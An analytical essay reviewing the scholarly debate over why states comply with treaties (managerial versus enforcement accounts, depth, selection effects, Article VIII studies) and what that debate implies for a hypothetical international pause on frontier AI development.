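# What the treaty compliance debate implies about a binding international pause on frontier AI

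## Why states keep treaties: the managerial account

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. If a state breaks a treaty, an international court can usually hear the case only if that state consents, and no world government or police force exists to enforce the judgment. Even so, the people who negotiate and apply treaties mostly assume that states will keep them. Scholars have argued for decades about whether that assumption is sound and, if it is, why states comply.

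The argument bears on a proposed pause, a binding agreement between states to stop developing more capable frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) until stated conditions are met. As of December 2026 no such treaty exists. Even if states keep most treaties, whether they would keep this one depends on why they keep the others. On the managerial account, most breaches come from unclear rules, weak capacity or slow change, and the best response is consultation, help and openness. On the enforcement account, the deeper a treaty is, the larger the penalty needed to keep states from breaking it.

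The best-known statement of the managerial account comes from Abram Chayes, a professor at Harvard Law School, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former Under Secretary of the US Air Force. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes 1993) covers treaties of some political importance in security, economics and the environment. *The New Sovereignty* (1995) develops the argument at book length.

### Compliance, effectiveness and depth

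Compliance means that a state's conduct matches what a treaty requires. Effectiveness means that the treaty changes states' conduct or reduces the problem that led them to make it. Compliance can be high even when a treaty does neither.

Chayes and Chayes illustrate the gap with whaling. Under a 1946 convention, an international commission set quotas for how many whales member states could take. The members, they write, "complied fully" with the quotas, but the whale population crashed anyway because the quotas were too high.

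This is wrong as history, though the evidence was only coming out around the time they wrote. The Soviet Union, a member, began a worldwide campaign of illegal whaling in 1948. *What's the catch?*, a study of the reliability of whaling records, gives an estimate of 178,811 unreported Soviet catches over thirty years, known from internal industry reports that stayed secret until the 1990s. Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell (2011), in *Soviet illegal whaling*, report that Soviet fleets in the Antarctic declared 185,778 whales over forty years but killed at least 338,336. They attribute several population crashes to the illegal catch. The commission had no independent observers until 1972, and the cheating continued after they came aboard.

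The distinction still holds after the correction, since quotas set too high would have depleted the whales even if every captain had obeyed them. But the case also shows that a compliance record can look good largely because verification, the means by which parties check each other's compliance, is poor. For decades the official figures appeared to show members keeping the treaty. *Genetic evidence of illegal trade in protected whales* adds that Japanese shore stations falsified their records into the 1980s. It concludes that the history of whaling gives little assurance that states will honour agreements without independent and transparent monitoring.

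Depth is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A whaling quota larger than the fleets could ever fill would have no depth, and every member would comply with it. A pause would be much deeper, because it would require the leading AI powers to stop something they are working hard to do. Compliance figures from shallow treaties may therefore be very weak evidence of whether states would comply with a pause.

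Chayes and Chayes distinguish compliance from effectiveness but study compliance. They reason that states usually write treaties to produce conduct that should ease some problem, so compliance can serve as a rough first proxy for effectiveness.

### Why nobody can measure the general level of compliance

The American international lawyer Louis Henkin wrote in *How Nations Behave* that "almost all nations observe almost all principles of international law", and that they meet almost all of their obligations "almost all of the time". The legal scholar Anthony D'Amato says that if any sentence about international law has stood the test of time, it is this one. Chayes and Chayes, whose case the claim would support, remark that people often repeat it but that nobody, so far as they know, has supplied any empirical evidence for it.

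The difficulty is deciding what to count. Their example is Iraq, which had always respected the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but had invaded Iran and Kuwait. That could count as three cases of compliance and two of breach, or every quiet year on the Turkish border could count as a separate case of compliance. Any percentage would depend on this choice, and the facts don't determine which is right.

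Chayes and Chayes apply the same test to realists, who explain the conduct of states by power and interest. Realists hold that a state keeps a treaty only while doing so serves its interests. Machiavelli said the same of prudent rulers, and modern realists also count the value of a good reputation and of other parties' continued compliance. With these included, however, an analyst can find an interest behind almost anything a state does, so the claim that states follow their interests no longer rules out any outcome. Chayes and Chayes conclude that both the lawyer's maxim and the realist's are background assumptions that statistics could not confirm or refute in their general form.

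The article's closest thing to a count is in a footnote. The political scientist Robert Keohane surveyed two hundred years of American foreign relations and found only forty "theoretically interesting" cases in which an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of whether to comply. Chayes and Chayes cite this to support their view that states seldom break treaties wilfully, but it could as easily mean that American commitments were seldom inconvenient.

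So they choose between the assumptions by asking which is more useful for improving compliance. They think the realist assumption leads straight to military and economic sanctions, which governments rarely use, and draws attention away from the institutions that do most to secure compliance in practice. They therefore assume that states generally tend to comply. This is a modest claim with limited uses. Neither Henkin's sentence nor the cynic's maxim can serve as a base rate for a pause. One cannot argue from Henkin, for example, that states keep 95 per cent of treaties and would probably keep this one too.

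### Grounds for assuming that states tend to comply

Chayes and Chayes give several reasons to find the assumption plausible, but add that these reasons need not produce compliance in any particular case.

One reason states keep treaties is that governments have limited time and staff for analysis and do not reopen every question every week. Where a treaty covers an activity, following the rule takes less work than deciding afresh. Bureaucracies reinforce this because they run on routines. Once a treaty is part of the routine, an official who wants to break it openly faces a heavy burden of persuasion, and opponents inside the government usually end up arguing about what its words mean. This reasoning holds only if there is no convincing evidence that circumstances have changed since the original decision. AI moves so fast that officials could produce such evidence every few months.

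Treaties also tend to reflect the interests of their parties, because states take on treaty obligations only by consent. Chayes and Chayes go further and argue that negotiation changes what governments take their interests to be. Before the talks on the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, the US State Department drafted a position that the departments of Commerce and Energy, the Environmental Protection Agency, NASA, the budget office and several other bodies had to clear. Governments then bargain with each other in much the same way, often for years. By the end, many officials have a stake in the text. The trade lawyer Robert Hudec recalled that in the first decade of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, its meetings resembled a reunion of its drafters, who would have found a violation personally embarrassing.

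Their own counter-example is the Law of the Sea. The United States sponsored the negotiations, which lasted more than ten years, but a new American administration found the result unacceptable and derailed it. A long negotiation evidently shapes the interests of its participants more than those of their successors.

The last reason states comply, on this account, is the norm that treaties bind (*pacta sunt servanda*). Chayes and Chayes imagine the Soviet Union building a national missile defence. Without the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, this would have been lawful, and the United States would have responded with its own missile defence or another suitable move. Building it in breach of the treaty would have provoked broad hostility and damaged cooperation for years. They conclude from this difference that obligation has a force of its own. A realist could reply that American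 hostility is just one more disadvantage for Moscow to weigh.

The strongest circumstantial evidence that Chayes and Chayes offer is the care states take over treaties. Foreign ministries would hardly spend years on drafting if they thought the words constrained nobody. That seems right, but governments would take the same care if they feared only how others would react to a breach, and Chayes and Chayes allow that some of the care goes into limiting the state's own commitment. The evidence therefore does not show which of the two schools is right. This matters less to Chayes and Chayes, who offer a working assumption, than to anyone who cites them as having proved that states are law-abiding.

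### Three sources of breach

Chayes and Chayes cite ambiguity, limited capacity and time to explain why states that generally mean to comply so often seem not to. As lawyers, they treat these as defences a state might offer when another accuses it of a breach. If the other parties accept the defence, strictly speaking no violation has occurred.

The first explanation for apparent breaches is ambiguous treaty language. Negotiators cannot foresee every case, and sometimes they choose a vague formula because they cannot agree on a precise one. Treaties vary widely in detail. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which forbade nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, had five articles on two or three pages, while the later Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty was the size of a telephone book. But detail is only a limited remedy, because precise rules create loopholes and invite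 the argument that whatever the text omits is permitted. In the Nixon years, when trade rules forbade import quotas, American lawyers devised an arrangement under which private Japanese steel producers "voluntarily" limited their sales to the United States. Chayes and Chayes leave open whether this was a breach, which illustrates their point that a treaty's text may not settle such questions.

States also exploit unclear rules. Under an arms agreement that prohibited deliberate concealment, the United States put opaque shelters over its missile silos during modification work. Later, when the Reagan administration was developing space-based missile defences, the Defense Department set up a legal unit to check each test against internal rules for staying within the ABM Treaty. The unit applied the rules conscientiously, but they were classified, so no Soviet lawyer had seen them, and they depended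 on design features that an outsider could not necessarily observe. Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests checked in the same way.

How much limited capacity affects compliance depends on the treaty. Any state, however poor, can refrain from exploding nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Cutting sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 per cent is harder because the emissions come from power stations and cars, so the government has to pass laws, write regulations, and find the inspectors and money to make private parties obey. Many developing countries cannot do this without help, and early failures to report data under the ozone treaty were largely due to limited capacity. Rich states also fail to control private parties. Iraq's secret nuclear programme bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, where one would expect export controls to be strongest.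 A pause on frontier AI would be a prohibition, like the test ban, but governments would have to impose it on companies, as they do with emissions cuts.

A treaty that requires social or economic change takes time to produce it, so compliance measured early will look worse than it is. Negotiators often plan for this by allowing transitional periods, or by starting with a weak agreement and strengthening it later. In 1979, European states agreed only to cooperate on cross-border air pollution, then accepted limits on sulphur in 1985 and on nitrogen oxides in 1988. Human rights treaties are the extreme case, and Chayes and Chayes concede that some states signed them with no serious intention of complying.

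Chayes and Chayes accept that states sometimes violate treaties deliberately, but say this is infrequent. They support the claim with "a passing familiarity with foreign affairs" and Keohane's forty cases. This is the weakest part of their argument. They have shown that nobody can measure the general level of compliance, so they are in a poor position to say what share of breaches is deliberate. Well-informed observers also see a biased sample of breaches. A late report or a quarrel over wording is public almost by definition, whereas a state that cheats deliberately will try to hide it. The Soviet whaling fleets hid their cheating well enough that Chayes and Chayes used the whaling quotas as an example of full compliance.

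### Remedies, and the case against sanctions

Each source of breach has its own remedy. Better procedures for settling disputes deal with ambiguity, and technical and financial assistance deals with weak capacity. Transparency, meaning a steady flow of information about what each party is doing, should bring national policies into line with the agreed standard over time.

A process that Chayes and Chayes call jawboning ties these together. A state whose conduct looks suspect has to give reasons for it, and other governments, the treaty's organisation and outside groups examine those reasons. If the trouble is a misunderstanding or a shortage of money, the parties can fix it. Otherwise, the state gradually runs out of excuses, until it must either conform or openly flout an obligation whose meaning is no longer in doubt. Even powerful states find that position uncomfortable. In the leading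 example, the Soviet Union eventually admitted that its radar station at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia breached the ABM Treaty and agreed to eliminate it.

The managerial case against sanctions is partly practical. Sanctions burden the state that imposes them, they are hard to organise, and it is doubtful whether they work. *The New Sovereignty* adds that treaties rarely give anyone the authority to impose them. Sanctions also generally need a great power to lead them, so they fall unevenly and look illegitimate. The rest of the case follows from the diagnosis, since punishment does nothing for a state that misread the rule or lacks the staff to apply it. *Who Killed Sovereignty* (Perez 1996), a review of the book, quotes its verdict that coercive enforcement is "as misguided as it is costly". Instead, a state's need to remain a member in good standing of the many regimes it depends on should hold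 it to its obligations.

Downs, a critic of the managerial school, writes in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* that it regards formal enforcement provisions as almost irrelevant. The 1993 article is a little more guarded, since it makes an exception for "egregious cases", and its own examples contain a good deal of coercion. After years of fruitless exhortation, Japan joined a temporary halt to whaling when the United States threatened trade sanctions. It accepted a ban on ivory imports in 1989 under hints of further trade sanctions and a threat to move the next conference from Kyoto. American pressure ended plans for plants in South Korea and Taiwan that could have yielded material for nuclear weapons. In each case, a state wanted something that others were determined to deny it, and talk alone had either failed or not been tried.

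Perez raises the related objection that management suits parties who share a purpose but differ over how to carry it out, and is poorly suited to conflicts of fundamental value. Some supporters of the whaling moratorium wanted to save the stocks so that hunting could resume, while others thought commercial whaling was wrong in itself. No amount of clarification would have reconciled them. A pause could face the same problem if some parties saw it as a short delay for safety work and others hoped it would never end.

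### Acceptable levels of compliance

Finally, Chayes and Chayes argue that treaties should aim at an "acceptable level of compliance", and they compare treaties to speed limits. On American interstate highways, the average speed is perhaps ten miles an hour above the limit, the police rarely stop anyone within that margin, and most communities are content. The authorities care about keeping the excess within bounds. In Chayes and Chayes's account, the parties to a treaty set the acceptable level by political bargaining, since nobody can put figures on the costs and benefits of a little more enforcement.

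The acceptable level of compliance should be stricter the more the parties rely on one another's performance and the more they give up by doing so, so one would expect states to tolerate the least noncompliance in matters of national security. Chayes and Chayes find this only partly true. States have dealt severely with signs of cheating on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But successive American administrations sent Congress long lists of alleged Soviet violations of arms agreements and made no serious move to withdraw from the treaties. In their view, none of the alleged violations threatened American security or the basic bargain, so Washington tolerated marginal breaches to preserve restraint on what mattered.

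Managerial theorists conclude that a treaty can survive some cheating, because parties that benefit on balance will keep complying despite a few free riders. But they also suspect that the treaty might collapse after a certain number of defections, or after one flagrant breach by a major party.

That qualification would matter a great deal for a pause. A driver ten miles over the speed limit gains a few minutes and takes nothing from other drivers, but a breakout, in which a party secretly or openly resumes forbidden development to get ahead, might take a great deal from the other parties, and a single breakout by a leading AI power might be enough to do so. Chayes and Chayes report a more useful standard from arms control verification. Officials in the Carter administration wanted the United States to be able to identify significant attempted evasions of an arms treaty in time to respond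 effectively. By that standard, how much cheating would be tolerable under a pause would depend on the response window, the time that other parties have to act after a breakout begins and before it becomes decisive. If the window were long, the parties could talk through minor breaches, but if it were very short, the acceptable level of compliance would be close to total.

### What endemic breach would mean

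Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that good management has limits. If violations and disputes over enforcement become endemic, they write, the original bargain probably "did not adequately reflect the interests" of those living under it. They also admit that a state's incentives may change between signing a treaty and carrying it out, especially for the parties that gave up the most in the compromise. By this reasoning, persistent cheating on a pause by a leading AI power would be a sign of a bad bargain, which more consultation would probably not fix.

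In the same pages, Chayes and Chayes concede that governments consider the prospects for compliance while they are still negotiating. If compliance looks doubtful, essential parties may refuse stringent rules and settle for "a looser, more general engagement", which Chayes and Chayes see as a possible first step towards something more serious. Some demanding treaties are therefore never signed in their demanding form, so a high rate of compliance among existing treaties may be partly due to how little they require, which is the critics' starting point.

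## The objection that states comply because treaties ask little

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept most of the managerial school's findings, including that states generally keep their treaties with little enforcement. They reject Chayes and Chayes's conclusion that future agreements can also manage without much enforcement. They argue that compliance is high and penalties are rare because most treaties require only modest departures from what states would have done anyway. A state that would gain almost nothing by cheating needs almost no threat to make it comply. Stricter treaties would give states much more reason to cheat, and Downs and his co-authors see very little evidence that such treaties can work without better enforcement.

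The argument covers only treaties in which states agree to cut back something that harms them collectively, such as tariffs, arms or pollution. Supporters of a pause think unrestrained AI development does this kind of harm, so on their view the argument applies to a pause treaty.

### The school orchestra

The paper illustrates the managerial school's mistake with a story about a school board member who has pushed to cut "frivolous" spending. After a music teacher writes that such cuts ruin school orchestras, she attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, and fifteen in a rival district that has cut nothing. The orchestras in both districts make about equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But an orchestra that rarely rehearses can avoid mistakes by playing easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler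 or Stravinsky. She can't learn much about rehearsals by counting mistakes unless she allows for the difficulty of the music.

States choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect members to break continually. This makes it difficult to learn from signed treaties, which is known as the selection problem. Compliance would be high if states were willing to keep any treaty, with or without penalties, but it would also be high if they signed only treaties that needed no penalties. The compliance record looks the same in both cases, but it is encouraging for a pause only if states would also comply with demanding treaties.

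Raustiala (2000) argues in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* that the level of compliance depends largely on where negotiators set the legal standard relative to what states are already doing. States can also comply by accident. After the Soviet Union broke up, its successor states complied perfectly with many environmental treaties because economic collapse had reduced pollution from their factories. Henkin's maxim would be just as true if international law merely described what states did anyway. Raustiala concludes that "evidence of compliance without more is largely meaningless".

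A law can also have an effect when compliance is poor. Los Angeles has failed for decades to meet the standards of the US Clean Air Act. In the late 1980s it could exceed the ozone limit on 180 days in a year, but by 1999 the estimate was under 60. Raustiala allows that other causes may have contributed, but few people would say the law did nothing. Similarly, a demanding pause that states followed imperfectly might achieve more than an undemanding one they followed fully, provided that none of the violations was a breakout.

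### Measuring depth

Downs and colleagues account for how much a treaty requires of states by measuring its depth. Ideally, depth would be the share of the possible collective benefit that a treaty captures. Since nobody can work out what a perfect treaty would achieve, they instead measure how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. For a pollution treaty, this is the gap between the emissions it permits and the emissions that would have occurred without it.

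Nobody can observe those other emissions, so they have to be a guess. The paper suggests using either the situation when states signed or a projection of the trend in earlier years, and calls both estimates "quite crude". The choice between them would matter a great deal for frontier AI. A freeze at today's level of capability looks like an enormous sacrifice compared with the trend, but like none compared with the situation at signing, since nobody has to give up a system they already have. The trend is clearly the better guide here, because AI companies and their governments want the next system.

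### Coordination games and mixed-motive games

How much enforcement a treaty needs depends on what states could gain by breaking it, and for some treaties they would gain nothing. Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which no one gains by departing from an agreed rule once the others follow it. Downs's examples are the rules for bank transfers between countries, for handling emergencies at sea and for notifying other states of nuclear accidents. States may argue over which rule to adopt, but once they agree, they don't need penalties to make them follow it.

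In a mixed-motive game, all parties gain from cooperating, but each gains more by cheating while the others comply. The best-known version is the prisoners' dilemma, and tariffs are a standard example. Two countries may both be better off with low tariffs, but each government would like the other to open its market while it keeps protecting its own industries in return for their political support. Something has to offset that temptation. In Downs's example, deterring a violation that would save a state twenty million dollars in pollution controls takes a larger penalty than deterring one that would save two million.

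Downs and colleagues admit that their argument "fizzles" if mixed-motive games are much rarer in practice than game theorists assume. Managerial writers usually assume that they are, without saying so. The question is hard to settle because outsiders can't easily find out what a government would gain from breaking a treaty.

The temptation to cheat on a pause would depend a good deal on what governments believed about frontier AI. If every leading AI power thought that pressing on would probably end in disaster for itself as well as for others, none would expect to gain by cheating, and the pause would be close to a coordination game. If they thought that whoever reached the next level first would gain a lasting advantage, it would be a mixed-motive game with an unusually large temptation to cheat. Governments might also disagree with each other, or change their minds after signing.

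### The tariff model

The paper's central claim is that deeper treaties need larger penalties, and a simple model shows why. Two states each start with a tariff of 100 per cent and consider treaties that would cut both tariffs by the same amount. If one of them cheats, even slightly, the other suspends the treaty for a fixed number of periods, and both go back to high tariffs. After that they start cooperating again. A state has no reason to cheat as long as its immediate gain does not exceed what it later loses from the punishment:

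G ≤ L × (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

Here G is the extra benefit a state gets by cheating for one period while the other complies. L is the treaty benefit it loses in each period of punishment, and n is the number of those periods. The discount factor δ is the value today of one unit of benefit in the next period. Downs and his co-authors set it at 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of 5 per cent.

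With that discount factor, the sum in brackets is 0.95 for one period of punishment, about 1.85 for two, and 19 if the punishment never ends. So even permanent suspension, which game theorists call the grim strategy, deters a state only if its gain from cheating is at most 19 times what the treaty is worth to it per period.

As the tariff cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. The model implies that doubling a small cut roughly doubles the benefit and quadruples the gain from cheating. In the paper's example, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent needs a threat of only two periods of punishment. Longer punishments support deeper cuts, though each extra period adds less than the one before. Even endless punishment can't support a cut deeper than 37.19 per cent.

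These figures are illustrative, and different assumptions about what the states want would give a different ceiling. In general, a limited set of punishments can support only a limited depth of cooperation. A fair penalty, such as one that fully compensates the victim, may still be too small to deter cheating, because the cheat may gain more than the victim loses.

The model also assumes that the game continues after a state cheats, so the injured state can restore its own tariff and the cheat bears the consequences for many periods. A state considering a breakout in AI might expect to become too strong for anyone to punish. The right-hand side of the inequality would then be close to zero, however harsh the threatened penalty. A pause would therefore depend on how long the other parties had to respond as well as on what they threatened to do.

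### What counts as enforcement

In the model, the size of the penalty matters more than its source, and Downs and colleagues say that it can come from almost anywhere. Enforcement therefore doesn't require a world police force or a court with power over states. The penalty may come from a formal procedure for settling trade disputes, from one powerful state acting alone, as when the United States threatens trade measures over fisheries and wildlife, or from domestic courts, as in the European Union. A government can also link one issue to another, as the United States did with the Soviet Union in the Kissinger years. Like most managerial writers, Downs and colleagues suspect that the most effective schemes are decentralised and don't need every member to act together.

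Downs defines enforcement even more broadly, as the whole strategy states use to create expectations about what will follow a breach. Withholding a promised loan, shutting a state out of other agreements, or suspending talks on an unrelated subject would all count. He thinks much of the disagreement with international lawyers comes from this difference in definition, since lawyers tend to look for penalties written into the treaty.

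That seems right, and it narrows the disagreement considerably. Downs's definition of enforcement covers both the American trade threats that brought Japan into the whaling moratorium and the loss of good standing on which Chayes and Chayes rely. The two schools still disagree about whether a treaty's designers need to plan for these consequences and make them more severe as the treaty gets deeper. Chayes and Chayes would mostly leave them to arise during argument and consultation.

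Downs also describes how decentralised enforcement weakens as a treaty gains members. Punishing a cheat is a burden on whoever does it, and the more members there are, the more each is tempted to leave the job to someone else. If the treaty produces something like cleaner air, the others can't shut the cheat out of the benefits, so they have to find a penalty in some other field, such as trade. The safety benefits of a pause would also be impossible to withhold from a cheat.

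### Evidence from trade, Europe and fisheries

Downs and colleagues cannot observe governments' real incentives, so they look for indirect signs. If they are right, most treaties with weak enforcement should be shallow, treaties that deepen over time should acquire stronger penalties, and violations should often be deliberate.

Proponents of this objection find that many weakly enforced treaties were shallow. They cite several US-Soviet arms agreements that allowed what both sides already planned, and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, because most of the emissions cuts came before states ratified it. These readings depend on contestable guesses about what states would have done without the treaties.

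Agreements that have deepened over time are a better test, and the paper's main example is trade. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a state that lost a dispute could veto the ruling against it, and members used formally authorised sanctions only once in the agreement's history. The Uruguay Round, which created the World Trade Organization (WTO), both lowered many more trade barriers and strengthened enforcement. Rulings now took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject them. Panels had to finish within eighteen months, and the right to retaliate became automatic if the loser neither changed its policy nor paid compensation. Similarly, as European member states took on deeper commitments in the Maastricht Treaty, they strengthened the European Court of Justice's power to monitor and punish breaches.

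In a set of multilateral environmental agreements, Downs later found a correlation of 0.74 between depth and the extent of enforcement, where 1 would be a perfect match. This strong correlation is a problem for the view that formal enforcement is almost irrelevant, because negotiators evidently don't share that view. But it does not show that the penalties worked, because the selection problem applies to the enforcement school's evidence too. States also choose how much enforcement to accept, and those most committed to a goal may be the most willing to accept both strict rules and strict penalties.

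Most examples of why states breach treaties again come from trade. European subsidies to oilseed producers, American limits on sugar, Japanese restrictions on beef and citrus, and Canadian restrictions on exports of unprocessed fish all broke GATT rules or undermined what other members could reasonably expect. Hardly anyone blamed confusion or lack of administrative capacity. Governments adopted these measures because domestic industries wanted them and rewarded politicians who obliged. The United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half of the cases it took to the GATT between 1974 and 1994.

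The record in fisheries was worse. Until shortly before the paper appeared, states complied poorly with the rules of eleven international fisheries commissions. This was partly a problem of capacity, since monitoring catches costs money, but many of the worst offenders were rich states that could have paid for it. They saw little reason to make their own fishermen obey limits that other countries' fishermen would probably ignore. Matters improved a great deal when coastal states gained control of waters up to 200 miles from shore, which made enforcement much easier. A 1995 agreement that settled a long North Atlantic dispute combined elaborate verification with stiff fines. By contrast, a plan to protect the Mediterranean won general agreement by dropping any meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution increased.

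The paper also cites the Washington Naval Treaty, where several parties built ships over the limits, and oil tankers, whose owners obeyed equipment rules once ports could detain their ships. It presents all of these as prominent counterexamples and doesn't claim that they are typical. They refute the view that deliberate cheating hardly matters, but they can't show how common cheating is.

### What the enforcement school concedes

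Downs and colleagues accept that some deep treaties have worked with little enforcement. Their examples are the arms reductions at the end of the Cold War, though they doubt that these were as deep as they looked, because the Soviet Union was collapsing.

Near the end of the paper, the authors make a more important concession. They think changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have produced more cooperation and compliance than all efforts at enforcement and dispute resolution combined. Such changes can remove the incentive to cheat, so even a strict treaty needs few penalties. For example, countries have lowered trade barriers partly because their governments came to believe in free trade, and partly because of exchange rates and worries about growth.

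The paper concedes this much but still insists on enforcement for a practical reason. Nobody knows how to change a government's beliefs or the relative price of weapons on demand, whereas policymakers have at least a crude idea of how to threaten a penalty. Changes in beliefs or prices can also weaken compliance. The paper argued that the regime against the spread of nuclear weapons was weakening because the weapons had become relatively cheaper. The same could happen to a pause if better algorithms or cheaper chips made forbidden development easier to carry out in secret.

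The paper also offers an explanation for why enforcement is so often weak. Political leaders know that a powerful industry may one day offer them a great deal to break the rules. They therefore prefer penalties high enough to stop constant cheating but low enough to let them cheat when the domestic reward is exceptional. Better administration won't change that preference. One possible answer is to admit only states that will seldom need to break the rules, so that the members can set a stricter standard and enforce it. The paper leaves open how often states have to choose between a deep treaty and a broad one. For a pause, restricting membership looks unpromising, because the states most tempted to cheat would probably be the leading AI powers, and a pause without them would achieve very little.

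### Do treaties constrain states or screen them?

Later researchers tried to deal with the selection problem statistically. The best-documented dispute concerns Article VIII of the treaty that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A state that accepts Article VIII promises not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions. If an importer owes money abroad, for instance, the authorities must let it obtain the foreign currency to pay. Members accept voluntarily and at different times, and they can't later withdraw their acceptance. The IMF publishes data on each country's restrictions, so researchers can compare states that have accepted Article VIII with states that have not.

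Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, studied 133 countries, with an average of about twenty years of data for each. After allowing for growth, reserves, the balance of payments and other economic conditions, she estimated that a country outside Article VIII had an 87% probability of restricting payments, compared with 69% for an otherwise identical country that had accepted the article. The effect peaked at about 27 percentage points two years after a country had lifted its restrictions and had almost vanished by the sixth year.

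The IMF seems to have done little to produce this result. It seldom punished breaches, and countries that borrowed from it were more likely to impose restrictions than others. Simmons thinks markets enforced the commitments. Investors and traders prefer countries that keep their commitments, so a government that broke a public promise would lose business. If so, the study partly supports both schools. The legal commitment mattered without formal sanctions, as managerial writers would expect, but it worked through a decentralised penalty of the kind Downs describes.

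Simmons acknowledged that she had not corrected for states choosing whether to sign. von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the data with that in mind. She compares the problem to a drug trial in which patients decide for themselves whether to take the drug. If sick people take it and healthy people don't, comparing the two groups shows very little about the drug's effect. The IMF generally urged members to remove their restrictions first, and encouraged them to accept Article VIII only afterwards. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 per cent to 31 per cent in the years before they signed. During the four years before signing, they already behaved like states that had signed.

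Von Stein then built a statistical model with which she tried to account even for unmeasurable motives, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy. She concluded that selection accounted for between 31 and 95 per cent of the effect found by the standard method. In the first year after a country lifted its restrictions, the commitment still made it 13 percentage points less likely to restore them. After that, the effect almost disappeared. On this view, Article VIII mainly screens states. The effort needed to qualify keeps out governments that would not comply, and those that join comply for the same reasons that led them to join.

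Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that governments that mean to comply are more likely to sign a treaty, but that signing still constrains them because they then have more to lose by changing course. A government may also change its conduct before signing because it knows it will soon have a promise to keep, in which case that improvement is partly an effect of the treaty.

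They also found serious problems in von Stein's statistics. Her model included a variable that marked every year after a country had signed, which predicts almost perfectly whether it is a signatory. Standard estimation fails with such a variable, and the model gave 1,232 observations a probability of signing above 0.999999. When they ran the model without correcting for selection, the estimated effect in the first year rose only from about 10 to 14 points. Most of the gap between the two studies therefore came from other choices, especially how each accounted for the passage of time.

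Simmons and Hopkins preferred to compare signatories with similar countries that had not signed. For the 66 countries that signed during the period, they searched 1,634 six-year stretches in which a country had not signed, looking for close matches in past restrictions, economic conditions, openness to foreign capital and membership of the trade regime. They found matches for between 42 and 47 of the signatories. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1. For the year of signing itself, the estimate was 17.7 points, but the interval just included zero.

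This is reasonable evidence that Article VIII constrained some states, though the interval is so wide that the effect could be slight or very large. Matching also can't remove unmeasured differences, as Simmons and Hopkins accept. In their matched sample, about 66 per cent of the signatories still had restrictions just before signing, a much higher share than von Stein found among signatories in general. For the countries with restrictions, the obligation required a real change in policy, so it was not shallow, and the commitment still seems to have had an effect.

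However, applying the estimate to a pause would be a mistake. A state that restricts payments harms its trading partners a little, and markets punish it automatically, but investors might well reward a company that broke a pause and came out ahead. In a later review, *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (2010), Simmons distinguishes the burdens a state bears before it joins, which screen out insincere governments, from the penalties it would face after a breach, which constrain sincere ones when they are tempted. She calls the available corrections for selection "highly imperfect".

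If treaties do screen, the selection problem is less discouraging for a pause. Governments that expected to cheat, or expected others to, would often refuse to sign, so a signed pause would be some evidence that its parties meant to keep it. That evidence is weaker where cheating is advantageous and hard to detect, because an insincere government might then sign to hold the others back. It may also weaken over time. Von Stein concludes that if the conditions that led a state to accept Article VIII change, the legal commitment does little to constrain it. Even if she is only partly right, this is a serious worry for an agreement about a technology that changes so quickly.

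### Treaty effects across many fields

Article VIII is one article of one treaty, but a 2022 synthesis by Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues reviewed research on whether many different treaties achieve their aims. Hoffman, writing for Democracy Without Borders, says the team searched eleven databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, he explains that only about 82 reported their results in enough detail to combine statistically, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

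Poirier and Hoffman's summary of the results for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, reports that trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect overall. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with worse outcomes, including more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit when they face few consequences for ignoring them.

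The team also compared four features that negotiators can build into a treaty outside trade and finance: procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement showed any promise of making treaties more effective. By enforcement they mean formal penalties, and York University's *Do international treaties actually work?* (2022) gives financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies as examples. This finding is the broadest statistical support for the enforcement account, and it counts against the managerial school, which strongly emphasizes transparency.

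But the evidence is weaker than the headline finding suggests. Poirier and Hoffman say that many of the treaties without measurable effects have either failed or not been studied rigorously enough to tell. The selection problem also applies here, since negotiators don't assign enforcement provisions at random, and states that accept the risk of expulsion may be the ones that already intended to change. Transparency may also be necessary but not sufficient. A threat of punishment is of little use if nobody can detect a breach, and a study that tests each feature separately could easily fail to detect that enforcement depends on transparency.

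The team also found that studies showed larger effects when they measured from the date of signing than when they measured from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman infer that negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the legal obligation that follows. The finding would fit the view of Chayes and Chayes that negotiation changes what governments take their interests to be, but it would fit equally well with von Stein's view that states sign when they are already changing course. In her data, countries were less likely to restrict payments in the year they signed than at any other time.

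The synthesis also found that treaties negotiated in larger forums tended to have smaller effects. This is probably because negotiators weaken a treaty's requirements to get more governments with differing positions to agree. A pause might partly avoid this problem, because only a few countries have companies that build frontier AI, and they could settle the main terms among themselves before inviting others to join.

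## Draft agreements to halt frontier AI, and how much they ask

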